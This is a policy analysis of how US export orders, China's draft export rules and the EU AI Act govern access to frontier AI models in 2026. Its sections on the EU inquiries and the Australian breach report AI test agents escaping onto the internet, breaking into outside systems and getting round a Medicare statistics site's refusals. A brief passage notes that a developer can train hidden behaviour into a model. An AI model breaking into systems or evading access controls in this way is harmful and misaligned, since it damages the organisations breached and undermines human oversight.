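Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because the bureau can do little about chips that have already arrived. It cannot send officers into a building in Johor, but it can refuse the owner's next order. This is a much weaker threat to an operator that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to expand. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier arrangements of this kind contestable.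 The bureau will take comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Finally, the bureau removed the Diffusion Rule's control on weights from the regulations. This ended the American licence requirement for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, one month after China proposed to start licensing such weights. American law can still cover weights as technology, but they no longer have their own entry on the control list. An American developer can now normally send a closed model to a hospital in Nairobi without a licence, unless an embargo or a rule about military users applies or the department sends it a letter like the one in June.

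### Access, custody or computing power

The Commerce Department's June order controlled access to a model, China's draft would control custody of it, and the November rule controls the computing power behind it. Officials have to establish different facts about the people involved to apply each one.

| | June order | China's draft | November rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the state controls** | Access to two models | Custody of restricted models outside China | Computing power for rent |
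| **What officials look at** | The user's nationality | Where the copy is and who owns the cloud | Where the customer's parent company has its headquarters |
| **Who must comply** | The developer | The developer | Chip sellers, and in practice data centre operators |
| **A Chinese doctor at the Toronto hospital uses a hosted model** | Barred from the two models | Allowed | Not affected |
| **The hospital installs a closed copy** | Barred for the two models | Licence needed if the model is Chinese and restricted | Not affected |
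| **A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia** | Not affected, but barred from the two models | Not affected, unless it installs a restricted model there | Licence needed for the chips |

Nationality is the hardest of these facts for a company to check, as Anthropic found. A customer's headquarters is easier to check, because a data centre has far fewer large customers than a chatbot has users and already holds their contracts and payment records. But a company can move its headquarters or hide its owners behind intermediaries. If Manus had rented chips from Singapore as an independent company, American officials would have had to decide whether it was still Chinese. A developer can easily establish where a copy is when sending it, but the location is very hard to verify afterwards because copying a file leaves nothing for an inspector to see.

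The controls also work at different speeds. An access order can take effect in an evening and end just as fast. A custody rule matters only when a copy of the model is transferred, and the transfer cannot be reversed. Limits on computing power act over years, as chips wear out and better ones appear, but they affect any model the customer wants to train or run.

Chinese developers face both Chinese and American rules, which favour different ways of deploying models abroad. MOFCOM's rules make it easiest for a company to run a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. But if that cloud uses American chips and is larger than about 750 H100s, the supplier needs an American licence because the customer is Chinese. The developer could instead let a foreign company host the model for foreign customers, which might avoid the American rule but would require an ordinary Chinese licence. Publishing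 the weights avoids both problems. The Chinese licence is then automatic, and any cloud company can run the model for its own customers without serving a Chinese company. Z.ai already reaches customers through Amazon's cloud.

### Why nobody can switch off published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users download them, often from third-party websites, and run the model on their own machines without needing to contact the developer. The developer has no list of who holds copies, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. An order from the developer's home state would therefore not affect copies already downloaded. The state would have to find each one itself, mostly in places where its police have no authority.

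The developer has little power to stop misuse either. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. DeepSeek could have closed the attackers' accounts if they had been using a hosted model.

Legal controls also stop at publication. Like the American regulations, the Chinese draft excludes whatever has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Governments could write broader laws, but they couldn't enforce them. They can still regulate the decision to publish. China's draft would treat the release of a restricted model as an export that receives an automatic licence, and Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (2026) presents this as support for open-source development. Officials would also learn of each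 release before it happened, and they could later decide that some models needed a slower review. Until the ministries finish the catalogue, developers who have seen the draft have a reason to publish large models quickly.

A government can still influence the people who use the models. The United States could, for example, bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure and support American open models as replacements. These measures would have to work through American companies, because Washington has no more control over a downloaded copy of Qwen than Beijing does.

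Security would be one reason for a ban of this kind. A developer can train hidden behaviour into a model, as the Pentagon feared Anthropic might, and a company that downloads the weights seldom learns how the model was trained.

Users of open models have more control, though, than customers of American hosted services. Legion LegalTech lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June because of a letter to another company. If it had built its software on downloaded weights, neither Lutnick nor the Chinese government could have cut off its access that night. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that businesses which run open models on their own machines gain control over deployment, data and cost. MOFCOM used this argument when it objected to American threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, citing nearly 200 American start-ups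 that had urged their government not to cut off Chinese open models. The ministry has an obvious interest in those sales, and so do the start-ups, but only the start-ups' interest bears on independence, because they would have to pay for a replacement.

This independence covers only the version a company already has. Shivam points out that an open-weight licence may limit what users can change or redistribute, and that the training data usually isn't included. Without that data, users can adapt the model but can't rebuild it. An Indian company that had relied on each new Qwen release could keep running the last open version after Alibaba withheld the weights of its successor. To use the better model, it would need Alibaba's servers, and Alibaba or the Chinese government could then cut it off.

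## June to December 2026: what governments can do where the systems are used

The American and Chinese rules of autumn 2026 bind the companies that supply frontier systems, but most governments have no such company under their authority. When the US export order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, hospitals, banks and ministries abroad lost access to both models, and their governments had no legal way to restore it.

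### What allies said in June, and what they did

European politicians had long worried about a "kill switch", a foreign government's power to cut off technology that a country depends on. Fried reports in *Who Governs the Machine?* that France's official council on AI and digital affairs called the suspension "the materialization of the kill switch". Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said the suspension underlined Europe's "need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA, a think tank.

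Two other politicians, neither speaking for his government, were blunter. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, who warned that a dependent nation "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model. If he meant Fable 5, the pilots must have been at an early stage, because Anthropic had released it only three days before the order.

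Commentators mentioned two plans alongside the order, though neither was a response to it. The Commission had proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud computing and open source, earlier in June. Canada published its national AI strategy in the week that ended with the order, promising alliances with "like-minded countries" so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. Both plans were statements of intent, and neither gave the hospital in Toronto another model to use that month.

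At the G7 summit in France a few days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models, which was the nearest thing to an exemption for allies. As G7 members, Canada, Britain and Japan each had reason to want that status. CEPA objects that Washington could remove a country from a list of partners as easily as it had added it. Japan also had a separate dispute over export controls. American lawmakers had angered allied governments by introducing a bill to extend US restrictions to Japanese and Dutch chipmaking machines.

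Fable 5 became available to everyone again on 1 July, but European officials waited longer for Mythos. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the order interrupted this. It then took months for the EU to test the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an EU official admitted anonymously that the same thing could happen again. Bracy also cites a Wired report that dozens of European governments, companies and organisations were moving away from large American technology companies or planning to. That count mixes moves with plans, and moving email or files to a European supplier is much easier than replacing a frontier model.

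### The EU's powers since 2 August

The EU has more legal power than most host states because its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These extra duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. The duties began in August 2025, with more time for models already on sale, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

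The AI Office usually begins by holding technical discussions with the developer, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as the "first tool of choice". If these discussions fail, the Commission can demand documents and information, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access can extend to the weights, the source code and the servers that host the model, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs that would record the evaluators' work.

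The European Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it. If a developer offers during talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic reached a similar agreement with Lutnick in June, but he had no published procedure for it.

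In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the EU market before it opens a formal case. It must find a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the closest European equivalent of Lutnick's letter. A European order would have to rest on duties published in advance, and it would not affect customers outside the EU.

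The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for refusing information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for every breach. A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

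### How an order would reach an American company

The EU cannot send inspectors to San Francisco without American consent, so it needs a connection to the developer in Europe. The AI Act creates one by requiring a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative established there before offering a model in the EU, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The representative keeps the model's technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the developer breaks the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office, according to a summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Without a representative, the developer cannot lawfully sell in the EU. But the representative does not hold the model's weights, so an order addressed to it cannot change or stop the model.

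The Commission has far more influence because developers earn money from European customers and will usually change a product, or at least argue about changing it, before giving them up. An order to withdraw a model from the EU would also be easier to obey than the June order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a developer can usually tell from billing details and internet addresses which accounts are in the EU. It could close those accounts and keep serving customers elsewhere, but it could not recall open weights that European customers had already downloaded.

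The third connection is property, because under the EU treaties national authorities can collect a Commission fine through their own courts. They could take money in European bank accounts, equipment in European data centres and payments that European customers owe the developer. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, so a developer with no property in Europe could leave the fine unpaid if it never intended to do business there again.

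The American government could also prevent the Commission from testing a model. If the Commission demanded access while another order like Lutnick's was in force, its testers would count as foreign persons, so a developer that let them use the model without an American licence would risk criminal penalties at home. A developer that refused would risk a European fine. Most American companies would probably obey the American government, because it can arrest their directors. The Commission might also have little left to regulate, because the American order would already have taken the model off the European market.

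The AI Office is small for this work, with around 125 employees according to The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, says that is nowhere near enough. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people should work on supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. He also notes that the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of starting to enforce its law on large online platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

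### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data. Chinese companies were among the recipients.

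The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic too. During tests that summer, the companies' AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

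The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek, a small French technology site, reports in *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) that the Commission had received the replies by 24 November.

By 6 December the European Commission had confirmed only that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had fined neither company. Some headlines in October had said that the EU was already investigating them. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could start that month or be delayed until January.

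### Does the Act cover a test inside a laboratory?

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because both companies were testing when their agents got out. The text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The European Commission gives much the same account on its website.

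Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also read the exemption broadly, and complain that it leaves Europeans "unprotected". Their reading deserves some weight because Benifei helped write the law and would presumably prefer it to cover more. But the four are also campaigning for rules that would make AI companies liable for damage, and a gap in the existing law helps their case.

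The Commission disagrees. Regnier said it can enforce the Act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official made a slightly narrower claim in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying the Act applies once a model leaves the test and affects that market.

The text gives the Commission several ways to argue this. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that enters a real company's systems is not confined to a laboratory. The companies could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials, and that nobody planned these break-ins. Timing may matter more, because the exemption covers work done before a model is on the market or in service. It may not protect tests of a model that the company was already selling or that its staff were already using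 for everyday work.

The Commission has a better argument under the duty to reduce risks in Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with risks that come from developing them as well as from selling them. That requirement would mean very little if it covered nothing a developer did before release. The Commission could therefore accept that it does not regulate the test itself and still argue that the company failed to assess the danger of running it. Bloomberg's sources described the possible case in roughly these terms.

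If the companies' reading prevails, the EU could keep a dangerous model off its market but could not use the Act against a developer whose unreleased model broke into a European hospital's computers. Police and civil courts would have to deal with the break-in under ordinary laws on computer intrusion and damage.

### The Australian breach

Australia had to deal with such a case. On 18 June, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent looking up public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website had refused some of the agent's requests for information, and the agent got round the refusal.

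The harm was small. Researchers use the site for aggregated figures, and a separate system holds patients' records. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. While investigators were still at work, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian government sites, where they seem to have read only public pages.

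The government learned of the breach from OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and notified the agency that runs the site on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had spent the 30 days since the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". It sent the notice to a public mailbox where researchers report security flaws. Five days later, the agency passed the notice to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and electronic intelligence service, and Albanese told the public on 23 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported from emails and texts that there had also been delays in Canberra.

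Albanese complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long". His government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation with the Signals Directorate, and asked officials to move the statistics to a better-protected site. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the taskforce would consider whether anyone had committed a crime and whether Australian law was fit for purpose.

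Australian law forbids computer intrusion, but a prosecutor would have to establish who committed the offence. Such crimes usually require intent, and OpenAI's staff told the agent to find statistics, not to break in. OpenAI holds most of the evidence of what the agent did and what its developers knew about the risk. The company said it was giving technical information to the affected organisations. If it stopped, Australia would need help from American authorities to compel disclosure.

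Australia was not really a host state for this system. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, and there is no public evidence that the test's servers or users were in Australia. International law still lets Australia make rules about the breach, because the effects were on its territory. But Australia's power over its own market would not have prevented the breach, because an agent running abroad could still have visited an Australian website even if Australia had banned ChatGPT that spring. A better-protected site and a duty on developers to report such incidents quickly would have helped.

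### What a host state can order

A host state that does have the users or the servers on its territory has more choices:

| Measure | What the host state needs | What the measure does not achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban a system** | Customers or sellers it can give orders to | Deleting copies of open weights; stopping foreign agents from visiting local websites |
| **Fine the developer** | Money or property within reach, or a market the developer values | Making a developer stay |
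| **Inspect the model** | Servers on its soil, or a developer that wants to keep selling there | Access that the home state forbids |
| **Seize the machines** | Custody of the weights inside its borders, in readable form | New versions and expert support |
| **Buy elsewhere** | A good enough rival and time to switch | Independence from the rival's home state |
| **Order continued supply** | A local operator that holds the weights | Hosted access from abroad; new versions |

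In June, the most common European response was to buy from other suppliers. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, wanted to reserve Europe's market for European technology until Europe could build its own frontier models. That would protect European developers, but hospitals would have to use weaker models in the meantime, possibly for years. A government can switch faster to an open-weight model, most likely a Chinese one, if it is willing to use one despite doubts about its security.

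No host state can make a company abroad keep serving its citizens after the company's own government has told it to stop. The EU has tried something similar since 1996, when it adopted a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies from obeying certain American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies with American business left Iran anyway, because they feared the American government more than the EU. The EU has much less influence over a developer in San Francisco than it had over those European companies, whose own governments wanted them to stay.

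### What a "sovereign" contract changes

Suppliers sell "sovereign" contracts to customers who worry about being cut off. Depending on the contract, a supplier may promise to keep data in the customer's country, employ only local staff there, license the model to a local company, or fight foreign orders in court. The June order is a good test of these promises.

Keeping data in the customer's own country would have made no difference, because Lutnick stopped the supply of two models and did not ask for anyone's files. A customer whose records never left Ontario would also have lost both models.

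A supplier's promise to go to court would have helped little more. Suing a government does not usually suspend its order, so the supplier has to obey during the case unless a judge pauses the order. The June order ended before a court could rule on Legion LegalTech's challenge to it. A hospital could not easily have recovered its losses either, because supply contracts commonly excuse a company when the law forbids it to perform.

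Licensing the model to a local operator offers more protection if the operator holds the weights. Suppose a Canadian company had been running Fable 5 for the Toronto hospital on its own servers. Anthropic could not have sent it new versions after 12 June, but its copy would have kept working. The order also covered transfers within a foreign country, so the company would have needed an American licence to pass a copy to a hospital in Ottawa. But Washington would have had trouble stopping the company from running the model, unless it had American customers, chips or bank loans to lose.

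Some customers ask for escrow, in which an independent third party keeps a copy of a product and hands it over if the supplier fails. This works for ordinary software when the supplier goes bankrupt, but an order like the June one could forbid the transfer of a model. The customer is safer if it has the weights and a non-expiring key before any dispute begins.

Most developers will not give customers a copy of their best models, because they lose control of a copy once they hand it over. The Pentagon got one from Anthropic, but it has far more bargaining power than a Canadian hospital. Smaller customers will usually get hosted access in a local data centre run by an American company, which does not protect them from the developer or its government.

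Fried advises European governments and companies to treat frontier models as critical infrastructure and to ask how easily they could move their work to another supplier. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie quoted by Bracy, wants companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable. For the Toronto hospital, that would mean keeping an open-weight model on its own machines and regularly testing it on the summaries its doctors need. The model would probably be worse, but the doctors could use it the same evening.

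### The talks about human control

Allies could also try to settle by treaty when one country may cut off another's access to AI systems. Chatham House hoped that the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, would lead to further cooperation among countries without frontier developers. It thought that monitoring, emergency contacts between governments and technical means to switch off dangerous models needed some global rules, and that no agreement on them could work without the United States. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has since proposed talks with the main developers on how to "pace" the technology's growth.

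On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Its disclosure terms could help a country in Australia's position if they set a deadline for telling the government concerned.

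The United States and China have said less, and little of it is in writing. In September the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel to communicate about incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement after the talks.

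The British proposal and the American and Chinese statements are about people keeping control over machines, and they don't settle which government may order a shutdown. People were in control throughout the June episode, when a cabinet secretary signed the order and Anthropic's managers decided how to obey it. The United States could therefore sign a compact on human control and still cut off users abroad, such as a doctor in Toronto, without breaking it.

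An agreement that dealt with her problem would have to say which state may stop a system used in several countries, how much warning it must give the others, and how they can object. Governments have divided authority this way before, as the NATO agreement does for crimes by visiting soldiers. No government has yet published a similar division for AI systems.
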